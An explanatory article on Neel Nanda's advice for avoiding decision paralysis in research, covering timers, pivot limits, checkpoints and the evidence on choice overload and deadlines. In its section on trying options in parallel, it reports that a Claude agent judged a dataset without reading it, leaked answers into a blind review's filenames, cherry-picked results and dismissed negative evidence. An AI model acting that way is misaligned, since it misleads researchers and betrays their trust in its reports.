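# Neel Nanda's advice on avoiding decision paralysis in research

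## Why researchers get stuck on a choice

Option paralysis, which Neel Nanda also calls analysis paralysis, is the failure to act because several options are open and none is clearly best. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By the time he spoke to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025, he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom then worked at major AI companies. His advice to people who can't tell which option is best, condensed here from several posts written over several years, is to limit their deliberation, pick one, act, and check later whether it still looks right.

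Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal computations of AI models to learn how the models work. The field is young, and Nanda describes research in it as messy, confusing and often intimidating. He mentors newcomers through MATS, a programme in which new AI safety researchers, known as scholars, work on a project under an experienced researcher.

### Four stages, and a common confusion between two of them

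In a 2025 series of posts on how he does research, Nanda divided a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem or takes one from a mentor. In exploration, the researcher tries to gain information before there is a clear hypothesis. The project may have only a question to work from, such as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it further to hold conversations. Understanding begins once the researcher can write down specific hypotheses and say what evidence would count for or against them. One of Nanda's examples is the guess that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few well-supported claims and communicates them. Projects can also move backwards, and Nanda considers it normal to return from understanding to exploration.

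At every stage of research, there are many possible next steps, and the researcher can rarely predict how any of them will turn out. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because there would be little reason to run an experiment if its result were already known. Nanda concludes that "in practice, there's no such thing as the right answer" about what to do next, and that researchers have to accept this emotionally as well as intellectually. He found this hard himself. A former pure mathematician, he writes that he misses work grounded in "pure, universal truth".

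The claim that there is "no right answer" is too strong if taken literally, because Nanda also holds that some research actions are far more valuable than others, and that skill at choosing between them often separates a great project from a failed one. The two statements are consistent if "no right answer" means that researchers can't work out the best step in advance, even though some steps will look much better than others in hindsight. On that reading, judgement still matters, but researchers have to stop waiting for certainty.

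Nanda reports that junior researchers often get stuck early in a project and do not know what to do next. He thinks this happens because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have none of these. They also struggle to choose an experiment, because no experiment looks good when judged by how well it tests a hypothesis they don't have. They would find plenty worth running if they asked only whether an experiment might teach them something. Nanda therefore advises them to keep a stock of standard exploratory experiments and to stop looking for the best one.

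This diagnosis is Nanda's opinion, based on supervising more than 20 papers. A simpler explanation is that newcomers may lack research taste, the trained judgement of which problems, experiments and results are promising. Nanda says taste takes a long time to develop. A newcomer could know that the project is still in exploration and be stuck anyway, with no sense of where to look. Recognising the stage would relieve that person's guilt but wouldn't give them the judgement they lack, though the stock of standard experiments might substitute for it for a while.

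### The exercise plan that delayed all exercise

Nanda worked out much of this for ordinary life before he led a research team. *On Option Paralysis* begins with his own lack of fitness. The post is undated but almost certainly from 2020, because it is number 37 in a series and he last edited number 39 on 14 December 2020.

Nanda had known for at least a month that he should exercise more, but had done nothing. When he talked it over with his coach, he realized he was reluctant because he wanted to find the optimal form of exercise. The science confused him, and none of the many ways to start stood out. The coach answered that the best exercise is the one you actually do. Nanda picked Couch to 5K, a running plan for beginners, because it was obvious and available. He scheduled it for three mornings a week, promised a friend £20 for every session he missed without good reason, and was still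 running a month later.

Nanda had the same trouble with blogging. He spent about a month looking for the best platform, style and subjects before he published anything, and got started only by settling on one web host and committing to write daily. He went on to persuade five friends to start blogs, and all five had the same difficulty. Years later he told Wiblin that he is a perfectionist who is often reluctant to do things that seem risky, and that he broke the habit by challenging himself to write a post a day for a month. He credits the challenge with much of the public writing that helped build mechanistic interpretability as a field, and with meeting his partner. These are his own accounts of what worked for him, so they are weak evidence of how such a challenge would turn out for somebody else.

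From cases like these he drew up a list of risk factors:

- Perfectionism, including a feeling that something must be done right when the person cannot say what "right" would mean.
- Many options, with no obvious default that most people would settle on.
- Uncertainty about which option is best. There is always more to read and another person to ask, and because this feels productive it becomes a further reason to wait. Choosing wrongly also feels dangerous.
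- No deadline, and nobody to answer to, so that one more week of delay never seems to cost much.

Nanda wrote the list about life in general, but an early research project can easily fit every item on it. The possible experiments are open-ended, nobody knows which will work, reading another paper always counts as work, and the nearest external deadline may be months off. One of his examples comes close to the later diagnosis of stuck researchers. He felt he should start a blog post only once he had a clear view of the subject, but by far his most valuable posts were the ones that clarified his thinking as he wrote.

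Doing nothing can appeal even to someone who wants the result. In *The illusion of doing nothing*, an earlier post in the same series, Nanda describes a bias he noticed in himself after an internship in finance. When faced with a risky opportunity, he always felt more comfortable declining it. The option paralysis post builds on this idea. A perfectionist compares every real option with the perfect outcome, so each one feels like a loss, while inaction feels neutral. But inaction forfeits everything that an imperfect choice would have brought.

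Nanda's central argument is that doing anything at all provides "perhaps 80%" of a task's value, while the final details, on which the perfectionist spends all the effort, provide "maybe 20%". Deliberation also has an opportunity cost, because the time could go to something else. Nanda could write a blog post in two to three hours, so in ten hours of agonising over details he could have written about four. It also has what he calls a computing cost, which is the energy spent thinking about the decision and the stress and anxiety that come with it. He adds that a person who asks "now or later?" is often really choosing between now and never.

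The 80% figure is a rule of thumb that Nanda did not measure, and he hedges it with "maybe" and "perhaps". Its accuracy must depend on how much the options differ. It is believable for exercise, where almost any regular plan is much better than none and the second-best plan is nearly as good as the best. Research projects vary far more. A researcher who spends three months on a problem that turns out to be trivial has learned something, but may have gained much less than 80% of what a better problem would have given. In research, the argument applies best to small, frequent decisions, such as which experiment to run this afternoon, because a poor choice wastes only hours and the result helps with the next choice.

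### Do many options really paralyse people?

Psychologists have tested one item on Nanda's list, the number of options, in many experiments on "choice overload." In the best known, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 jams and gave every shopper who came over a dollar-off coupon. The larger display drew more people, but 30% of those who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

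In a second experiment, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30 options. Those with 30 options rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those with six. Only 12% of the group with 30 options took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, compared with 48% of the other group. Iyengar and Lepper also found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Of the three results, this is the closest to research because it concerns the quality of intellectual work after the choice.

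Later attempts to find the effect often failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. It measured each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups in units of standard deviation, with positive values meaning that more options made the outcome worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The original jam study scored 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88, but the average over all 63 conditions was 0.02, which is practically zero (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). A repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket, with 504 participants, also gave 0.02.

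The average near zero could hide real effects that cancel out, because the results varied more than chance would explain. People with expertise or firm prior preferences did better with more options. Journal articles reported somewhat more overload than unpublished manuscripts, a sign of publication bias. But when the team excluded its own experiments and those involving prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, the average rose only to 0.14, and the interval still included zero.

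Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found more support for choice overload, using 99 observations and 7,202 participants. They identified four conditions that make it more likely: the options are complex to compare, the decision task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, and they mainly want to choose with little effort. Once the analysis took these conditions into account, the overall effect of having more options was statistically significant, though that does not mean it was large. The two meta-analyses conflict less than they appear to, because one averages across a mixed collection of experiments while the other accounts for the circumstances of the choice.

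Chernev and colleagues also concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching afterwards are interchangeable measures of overload. A reanalysis by McShane and Böckenholt (2017), *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, casts doubt on that. It found that the effect varies substantially with the outcome measured, as well as with the four conditions. This matters for Nanda's argument because paralysis means not choosing, and evidence that people enjoy their chocolate less does not show that they fail to choose.

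The mixed results may come partly from the way researchers designed the experiments. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction follows an inverted U, rising with the first few options and falling after a turning point. Most experiments compare just two set sizes. If the turning point is ten options for a novice and 40 for an expert, comparing six options with 24 could show harm for the novice and benefit for the expert, and the two effects could cancel out on average. Zhang and Xu show mathematically that the pattern of disagreement in the published results would arise only if the curve does turn downwards and the turning point varies with the circumstances. This argument is indirect, because it relies on the pattern of published results rather than on experiments that trace the whole curve, but it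 would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no single curve to fit their data.

Having too few options is also a drawback. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more likely to do one, and more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one.

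These studies are mostly about choosing among goods such as jam, chocolates and pens, so we can only infer how much applies to researchers. Newcomers to a field do meet several of the conditions for overload, because their options are unfamiliar, they have no firm preferences, and no option is clearly best. Researchers also have to explain their choices to a supervisor, and Scheibehenne and colleagues report an experiment in which a large set made people less likely to choose when they knew they would have to justify the choice later. Experienced researchers seem more like expert shoppers, who benefit from having more options.

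A researcher's choice differs considerably from a shopper's, though. Researchers have to invent their options and can always invent more, whereas a shop sets out its jams. Researchers also choose repeatedly, learn from each choice, and lose working time if they don't choose, while a shopper chooses once and loses little by walking away.

Perfectionism, the first item on Nanda's list, has less support than one might expect. Psychologists use the term "maximisers" for people who search for the best available option rather than settle for one that is good enough. Maximisers tend to be less satisfied with what they pick. But four studies in the meta-analysis tested whether they suffer more from large sets of options, and the researchers could not establish that they do. A better questionnaire might change that result, and a general personality trait differs somewhat from Nanda's fixation on one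 perfect outcome.

The evidence that a missing deadline leads people to put off decisions is much stronger. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* (2020) put participants in imagined situations and recorded whether they chose, refused the options or deferred the decision. Low time pressure was the strongest predictor of deferral, with odds 48 times as high as under high pressure. Imagined decisions are easier to postpone than real ones, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. Lack of information and personal indecisiveness also increased deferral, in line with Nanda's point about uncertainty. People who deferred were less satisfied afterwards than people who refused the options outright.

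Time pressure can also make a large set of options less satisfying. In one of the chocolate experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed, Yoel Inbar and colleagues gave people six or 30 chocolates to choose from and made some of them feel rushed. The larger set barely affected satisfaction when people weren't rushed (*d* = 0.08) but greatly reduced it when they were (*d* = 1.21). Each condition had only 21 participants, so the exact size of the second effect is very uncertain. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much time people have relative to the information they must get through. If they are right, a researcher with a short deadline would benefit from considering fewer options.

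## Choosing under a time limit

Nanda's usual time limit for a decision is five minutes. In his post on option paralysis, Nanda tells readers to set a timer, generate ideas until it rings, pick their favourite by gut feeling and "run with it". His later advice to researchers adds that good prioritisation starts from a clear goal. Combining the two gives a five-step procedure. The combination is an inference, but each step is his:

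1. Name the goal, which depends on the stage of the project.
2. Set a timer for five minutes.
3. List as many options as possible without judging them.
4. When the timer rings, pick the favourite by gut feeling.
5. Start on it.

The third step matters most to a perfectionist. In *Taking the first step*, an earlier post about procrastination, Nanda explains that he can't produce ideas while insisting that every one be good, so he lists them freely first and selects afterwards. He usually finds selecting easy, and the list normally contains at least one idea interesting enough to act on without checking whether it is the best. The method probably also avoids the trouble that rushed people had with 30 chocolates, because a list written in five minutes is short and its writer already understands everything on it.

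Nanda offers some alternatives to the timer. The simplest is to take the obvious solution, which is how he chose his running plan. He also suggests imagining that the task is comfortably done a few weeks from now and asking what must have happened. Another option is to ask a friend and follow their gut feeling, because analysis paralysis is far easier for an outsider to resolve. The friend can then check that the work gets done. Researchers can use a mentor in the same way, which Nanda thinks is especially valuable for people prone to analysis paralysis. But he also tells them to overrule a mentor when their closer knowledge of the problem gives them reason to disagree.

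Nanda recommends spending longer than five minutes on choosing a whole project. He suggests taking at least an hour to write down 20 or more ideas, rating each by gut feeling, and examining only the top few. His questions for those few include what success would look like and how surprised the researcher would be if a month of work turned up nothing interesting.

### Deciding first, then working

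Nanda regards prioritising and executing as different mental modes and advises researchers to keep them separate. Once they have chosen a plan, they should work on it for a while without worrying whether it is the best one, and return to that question at a set time.

Nanda reports that when he tries to plan and act at once, he freezes and does neither well. He attributes this to limited working memory, citing experiments suggesting that people can hold only about four concepts in mind. Someone who is doing a task while comparing it with the alternatives soon exceeds that limit. A five-minute timer helps him because he then has one thing to do and no time to doubt whether it is the best choice.

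The explanation is partly a guess, but the practice makes sense without it, because a researcher who reconsiders the plan once a day spends less time and effort on deciding than one who reconsiders it every few minutes.

Nanda recommends writing a plan with a time estimate for each step, mainly because this exposes uncertainties and unnecessary steps. He expects to deviate from the plan a lot, and typically wouldn't spend more than a few hours on it unless a mentor was giving good feedback.

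A time limit only works if people take it seriously, and Nanda admits that he struggles to believe in deadlines that he has only declared. So he works in 50-minute blocks with a target for each, tells friends his commitments, and arranges to rehearse talks in front of someone a few days early. When he wrote the post describing these methods, he had never got financial penalties to work well, though his later promise of £20 per missed run seems to have worked. He also warns that motivation based on pressure and guilt is unhealthy, and tells readers to stop using these methods if they become unhappy.

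### First projects

Nanda sets time limits on whole stages of training for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small language model and learning the standard techniques, and then move on even if they don't feel ready. For the next two to four weeks, they should do throwaway projects of one to five days each. He warns that academic types may read papers for months before writing any code.

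People often get stuck looking for the "best" first project, and Nanda tells them they won't find it. Coming up with good research ideas is among the slowest skills to learn, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good. Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. A beginner could test this on a new model using the original data. Applying the same method to a concept other than refusal would be harder.

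Nanda gave the same advice in his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recommending unambitious projects that the researcher is willing to give up. He reasoned that nearly all the value of an early project is in what the researcher learns from it. A poorly chosen project can teach almost as much as a well-chosen one, so beginners' options are closer in value than they look. An experienced researcher who needs an important result can't assume that their options are this close.

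Searching for the best problem can also leave a team with nothing to work on. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes a team that tried to find the most important problem in AI alignment before looking for ways to learn about it. The team struggled to come up with ideas this way.

Taking longer to choose can still work if the time goes into trying things. The scholar who wrote *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* attended the programme in early 2026 under mentors other than Nanda. The scholar's group spent about five of the 12 weeks running small experiments and looking for a project that excited them, while most groups seemed to spend two weeks at most exploring. The scholar valued having this time. The group chose slowly but wasn't paralysed, because it was learning from experiments throughout.

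### When a quick pick beats a day of thought

Nanda's advice suggests that when options look about equally good, more thought can gain very little, so either is a reasonable choice. He doesn't state this rule explicitly in his guidance for MATS applicants or in the 80,000 Hours interview. MacIver (2021) comes closer in *How to make easy decisions*, calling a decision easy when no higher-effort way of making it is substantially better than some reasonable, low-effort way. Calling heads or tails is easy, for example, because no amount of thought improves the guess.

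An invented example shows how much depends on the gap between the options. Suppose a researcher has ten days and two possible projects, and a project's value builds up evenly over that time. The better project is worth 10 if the researcher works on it throughout. The researcher can spend the first day finding out which project is better, or pick one at random and start immediately. After two days of work, the researcher can tell whether the chosen project is the worse one.

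| Strategy | Projects worth 10 and 9 | Projects worth 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a day finding the better project | 9 | 9 |
| Pick at random and never switch | 9.5 | 6 |
| Pick at random, with a free switch after two days | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Pick at random, with a switch that costs a day | 9.5 | 8.7 |

A day of thought always leaves nine days for the better project, which gives a value of 9. If the projects are worth 10 and 9, a random pick averages 9.5, so picking at random is better than spending the day thinking. If they are worth 10 and 2, a random pick averages only 6, so the researcher should think first.

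Being able to switch changes this. Half the time, the researcher picks the project worth 10 and stays with it. The other half, two days on the bad project yield 0.4 and the remaining eight days on the good one yield 8, for a total of 8.4. The average of 10 and 8.4 is 9.2, slightly better than a day of thought. If switching uses up a day, the unlucky researcher ends with 7.4 and the average falls to 8.7. (With projects worth 10 and 9, a switch that costs a day isn't worth making, so the researcher stays put.)

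Under these assumptions, the day of thought never beats a random pick if switching later loses nothing. If switching involves some loss, the day of thought is better only when the worse project is worth less than 5. If switching is impossible, it is better only when the worse project is worth less than 8. The case for choosing quickly therefore depends on how little people lose by switching, as well as on how similar their options are.

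The example overstates the value of deliberation by assuming that a day of thought always identifies the better project. If it did so only 80% of the time, the average value of deliberating between projects worth 10 and 2 would fall from 9 to about 7.6. The example also understates the value of gut feeling, which should be more accurate than a coin flip. A researcher whose instinct is right 70% of the time would average 9.2, even with the loss from switching projects.

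However, this approach works only if two days are enough to reveal a bad project. Many research projects, good and bad, look equally unpromising for weeks, so a researcher may stay with a bad one or abandon a good one.

### Choosing experiments by information per unit time

Within a project, Nanda tells researchers to choose experiments by information per unit time, which is how much they expect to learn from an experiment divided by how long it takes. During exploration, researchers can rarely predict how much they will learn, but they can often estimate how long an experiment will take, so in practice the rule favours quick, rough experiments. Nanda suggests brainstorming faster ways to learn the same thing before starting any experiment longer than 30 minutes. Long, conclusive experiments make more sense in distillation, when the researcher knows enough to be confident they are worth running.

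Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose writing on prioritisation Nanda recommends, works through a numerical version of this idea in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He considers a project whose several parts must all succeed. Many people start with the easiest part because it is a pleasant warm-up, but if the hardest part then proves impossible, they have wasted the earlier work. Steinhardt recommends starting with the part that offers the most information per unit time.

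In one of Nanda's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher does the easy task first and it fails, they can skip the hard one and save 240 minutes. There is a 10% chance of this, so the expected saving is 24 minutes. Doing the hard task first gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, an expected saving of 18 minutes, so the easy task should come first.

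That calculation assumes that the researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt's other method assumes that the researcher can discover it with the same probability in each minute of work. If *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the time the task takes, the failure rate is ln(1/*p*)/*T*, or about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one. Since the researcher wants to find failures early, the hard task should now come first, by a narrow margin.

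Steinhardt says his numbers are made up and both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong. The reversal shows that his method can't settle close cases, but these hardly matter. The two orders here differ by six minutes of expected saving, and a researcher could easily spend longer than that estimating the probabilities. The method is more useful when the gap is wide, as when Steinhardt compares a 12-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a two-hour task that has a 65% chance. Starting with the shorter task saves 4.2 hours in expectation, compared with 12 minutes for the other order, and both methods favor starting there.

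Nanda thinks researchers can do even better by running small tests of whether each part of a project is feasible before completing any of them. Someone planning to build a large dataset and train a model on it could first download a few thousand examples and read some by hand.

One objection is that ideas in deep learning are very hard to falsify. A method may fail because the idea behind it is wrong, or because of a bug, poor data or a badly chosen setting. On this view, researchers learn little from one failure, and should quickly try many distinct approaches in the hope of finding an insight that generalises. Steinhardt acknowledges that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to implement an idea. He recommends working out why it failed, to rule out everything that would fail for the same reason. The two sides disagree about how often researchers can find that reason.

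A Stanford researcher's draft guide for students (Miranda, 2026) combines the two approaches. Students identify the assumption that would ruin the project if it were false, then find the easiest way to test it that week. For example, Miranda and two colleagues suspected that sudden jumps in the abilities of language models were an artefact of how researchers scored them. They changed the scoring metric with one line of code, generated arithmetic problems automatically, and queried an existing model instead of training their own, which gave them a plot within a week.

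The choice between these approaches is less pressing in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda notes that researchers in the field often wait only minutes or seconds between experiments, so they have time to try several ideas and still investigate why one failed.

### Evidence from deadlines and coin tosses

The best-known experiment on deadlines no longer counts as evidence. In *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) gave 60 people three documents to proofread over three weeks. One group had a deadline each week, another chose its own deadlines, and the third could hand in everything on the final day. The group with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for the third group.

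In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated this study and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the original data and concluded that it had been tampered with or fabricated. In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants exactly matched another participant's score on each of the three documents, and the matching participants' ID numbers were always ten apart. Participants' scores on one document also barely correlated with their scores on the others, whereas these correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication.

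Wertenbroch responded to these findings by calling the evidence convincing and saying that he had never had access to the data. He has asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said that neither his records nor his memory could explain them. The journal was still considering what to do at the end of August 2026.

Wertenbroch points out that other studies, including the replication, also found that people are willing to impose deadlines with penalties on themselves. That shows they want deadlines, but not that deadlines improve their work. These experiments were also about finishing tasks, while Nanda's timer is for making decisions. The study of imagined decisions, in which low time pressure strongly predicted deferral, is closer to his advice, but it didn't test whether a five-minute limit leads to good choices.

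In a field experiment published in 2021, the economist Steven Levitt studied people who let a coin toss help them make a decision they were struggling with, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. On important decisions, people whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change, and reported being happier six months later, than people whose toss came up for the status quo. This supports Nanda's view that people who are stuck are often too reluctant to act. It is weaker support for picking at random between two new projects, because Levitt compared making a change with leaving things as they were. His participants had also volunteered to consult a coin, and they rated their own happiness.

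### Trying several options at once

AI coding agents can remove some choices, because a researcher can have them try several options at once. In the invented example with projects worth 10 and 2, suppose an agent could do one project as well as the researcher does the other. The researcher would keep whichever proved better and lose no progress on it. If reading the extra results took half a day, the total would be 9.5, compared with 9.2 for a random pick with a free switch.

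In September 2025 Nanda recommended agents such as Claude Code mainly for throwaway work and first drafts, and warned that his advice on AI tools would go out of date quickly. At Goodfire, an interpretability company, every researcher and engineer uses AI tools daily. Its guide, *You and your research agent*, distinguishes agents that develop software from agents that run experiments. The distinction matters here because an experiment can run without errors and still give a misleading answer.

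In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a scholar who used Claude heavily in early 2026 describes running into this problem repeatedly. Claude would declare a dataset good after searching it for expected words instead of reading it. When asked to set up a blind review, in which other agents had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed, it often named the behaviour in the filename. It also cherry-picked results and dismissed negative evidence as noise. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but an agent that misreports results could lead a researcher to drop the better of two options.

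Running many experiments also costs money. MATS gave each scholar $1,000 a week for computing, and the author and a teammate asked for another $3,000. A few scholars whose projects involved reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and error, spent more than $40,000 in three months. Researchers with smaller budgets still have to choose which options to try, and everyone has to decide which results to check by hand.

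## Checking the choice and changing course

A researcher who picks projects by gut feeling will sometimes pick a bad one, so Nanda advises setting a checkpoint, a time fixed in advance for deciding whether to continue. With a checkpoint after two weeks, a bad pick wastes about two weeks instead of the months it can waste if the researcher never reviews it. The checkpoint also makes it easier to set aside doubts about the plan in the meantime, because the researcher already has a time to deal with them.

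Nanda's ideal is for researchers to make a best guess from very noisy evidence and act on it, but still notice when it no longer looks like the best option. He calls this a hard balance. His rules for when to stop make it easier, because researchers can reconsider their choice occasionally instead of constantly.

### How long to persist

Nanda sets time limits for pivoting, which means leaving an approach or project for another, and these limits get longer as the work gets bigger. Beginners start with mini-projects of one to five days and then move to sprints of one or two weeks, each spent on one project.

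| Type of work | When to check | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-project | After two hours without learning anything | Try another approach |
| Mini-project | After two or three dead ends | Feel free to pick another problem |
| Larger project | Every hour or two | Ask whether you are making progress |
| Larger project | After five hours without learning anything new | Probably try another approach |
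| Larger project | After two days without learning anything new | Seriously consider pivoting |
| Sprint | At the end of the one or two weeks | Pivot unless the project seems truly promising |

Most of these limits measure time without learning, not time without success. A failed experiment that rules out an explanation restarts the count, and so does an afternoon of reading a model's outputs if it gives the researcher a new idea. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan should be, so having no plan isn't a reason to pivot.

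This test is too easy to pass. Someone who fixates on one strange result may learn a new but unimportant fact about it every hour and never reach the limit. Nanda lists this among the common mistakes. The hourly check and the decision at the end of a sprint protect against it better because they make the researcher consider whether the work is leading to anything useful.

The exact limits are rules of thumb. Nanda doesn't explain why two hours becomes five for larger projects, but there are some likely reasons. Two hours is a quarter of a one-day project but a small part of a two-week sprint. Experiments in a mini-project should also be quick. Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes, so two hours without learning anything could mean two dozen uninformative plots. A larger project may need slower, more careful tests. A researcher who drops a mini-project on its first day also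 loses little understanding. One who changes approach within a project keeps most of what they know about the problem, which would explain why the limit for changing approach is always shorter than the limit for changing project.

At the end of a sprint, Nanda wants researchers to continue a project only if they have a reason to, whereas most projects continue until somebody finds a reason to stop. A project that is renewed after each sprint eventually becomes a long one. Nanda also tells beginners not to get attached to their first project, because they probably chose it badly.

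Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one idea in five deserves a long project. A researcher who gives each idea two weeks will need ten weeks on average to find a good one, while a researcher who gives each idea three months will need 15 months. This assumes that two weeks is long enough to recognise a good idea, which is not always true.

Daniel Tan, an AI safety researcher, sets a higher bar in *Notes* (2026). Tan can often tell immediately when something is excellent, and treats the absence of that feeling as a sign that it isn't. Tan's rule is to drop everything that falls short, including research projects that have not lived up to expectations, to make room for what is excellent. Tan thinks people carry on with mediocre work because of sunk costs, inertia and the fear of missing out. Guilt and obligations to collaborators can also keep them going, though Tan thinks collaborators benefit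 from hearing that something isn't working.

Tan and Nanda both think that continuing needs to be justified, but Tan relies on a feeling and Nanda mostly on time limits. A feeling is a reasonable guide for someone with good research taste. It is less reliable for novices, because Nanda finds that they often become convinced of their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. Tan makes an exception for situations that are likely to improve, such as starting out in a new field. That exception covers most of the people Nanda is advising, so Nanda's time limits are more useful to them than Tan's test.

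### The two-week limit on exploration

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind works to a similar limit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, recommends a time limit for projects that start from curiosity. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. It calls this target ambitious and says the right limit depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are and how many people are involved.

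During the two weeks, researchers can follow their curiosity, but at least every few days they should pause to ask what the big idea is and whether they are in a rabbit hole. When time runs out, they look for what the team calls a proxy task, an objective test of whether they have found something real and useful. If they can't find one but want to continue, they should set a second time limit and not extend it. The team suggests holding the check-in with someone outside the project.

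One of the MATS projects the team supervised gives an example of such a test. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin were comparing reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, with the ordinary models they are built from. They noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked. The ordinary model could also backtrack fairly well when given that opening word. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

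Researchers can pivot to a new method while keeping the same problem. In another MATS project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading pattern that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. They kept this goal through several failed methods and several candidate datasets, and eventually found that they could achieve it by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda says that researchers who have nothing to show after two weeks can try a different approach to the same problem or move to a different problem. He reasons that most possible directions are not fruitful, so researchers need something that makes them fail fast.

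One objection is that the greatest discoveries may come from open-ended work that would have looked hopeless after two weeks. The Google DeepMind team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much of this work to do. But they argue that curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies, and that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. They also say that readers can treat the limit as a reminder to check in after two weeks, and carry on if they still have ideas or see progress. This is looser than the rule of one extension, and it would let many people stay in a rabbit hole because they still have ideas.

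The post presents Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic as an unusually successful exception. One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the Assistant. This gave them concrete questions to test, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Looking for a proxy task from the start might have led nowhere.

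Google DeepMind's explanation is that Lindsey's team has great research taste and is often the first to look inside a new frontier model, where the chance of finding something interesting is high. It expects few readers to be in that position. This seems right for newcomers, who have neither advantage. But the Assistant project is also a single success chosen for the post, so it doesn't show how many two-month explorations end with nothing.

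As a compromise, the team often recommends that less experienced researchers choose a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then decide whether to keep the task or replace it.

### What to ask at a checkpoint

Nanda recommends checking at least once a day that the current work is the highest priority, and reflecting at more length at least once a week. His questions for the weekly review include what the goal is, how much progress there has been, what took the most time, and what got in the way. He also asks what mistakes he made and how he could change his approach to avoid repeating them.

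Nanda writes down goals at three levels: a goal for the whole project, usually measured in months; a sub-goal for the current part, measured in weeks; and an objective for the next few days. This helps because a researcher can meet every short-term objective while the project drifts from its purpose. He says people would be shocked at how effective it is simply to ask someone whether they are doing the best thing for the project's goals.

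He also advises researchers to write down why they think an experiment is the right choice and check later whether they were right, which turns a vague intuition into a testable prediction.

After each mini-project, Nanda recommends spending at least an hour on a post-mortem, reviewing what the researcher tried, what worked, what went wrong and what they would do differently. After a sprint, the post-mortem takes an hour or two and comes before the decision about whether to pivot. Nanda thinks that knowing when to pivot takes a long time to learn, because feedback on each decision takes weeks to arrive. A researcher who does two-week sprints makes only about 25 of these decisions a year, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each, even if that means spending an hour reviewing a project that lasted only a day.

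### Hindsight and unrealistic expectations

A review can do harm if the researcher judges past choices by what they know now. In *Your Standards are Too High*, a post from shortly before the one on option paralysis, Nanda describes judging his own actions with hindsight, even though people act under uncertainty. He gives the example of group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry, which feels obvious to him now but took mathematicians decades to get into its modern form. His own mistakes and the rabbit holes he has gone down feel obvious to him in the same way.

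Suppose the best project available has a 30% chance of success. Choosing it is correct, but it will fail seven times out of ten, and the reasons will seem obvious in hindsight. Someone who judges the choice by its result will usually conclude that they chose badly. A researcher who wrote down their reasons at the time can judge the choice more fairly, by whether it made sense given what they knew. Nanda says he has to record how things felt at the time to get anywhere with this problem.

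He adds that guilt makes him avoid looking closely at his mistakes, so he learns less from them. Guilt probably also makes paralysis worse. If every failed project counts as a personal failing, the next choice will feel more dangerous.

Expectations about speed can be just as unrealistic. Nanda once spent between 20 and 40 hours preparing and giving a talk, including background reading. He was very happy with it, but still felt it should have taken ten hours at most. He recommends recording how long tasks take and using those times to estimate future tasks. He always feels slow when he writes blog posts, but he can see from his records that he is usually working at his normal pace of 20 to 30 words a minute.

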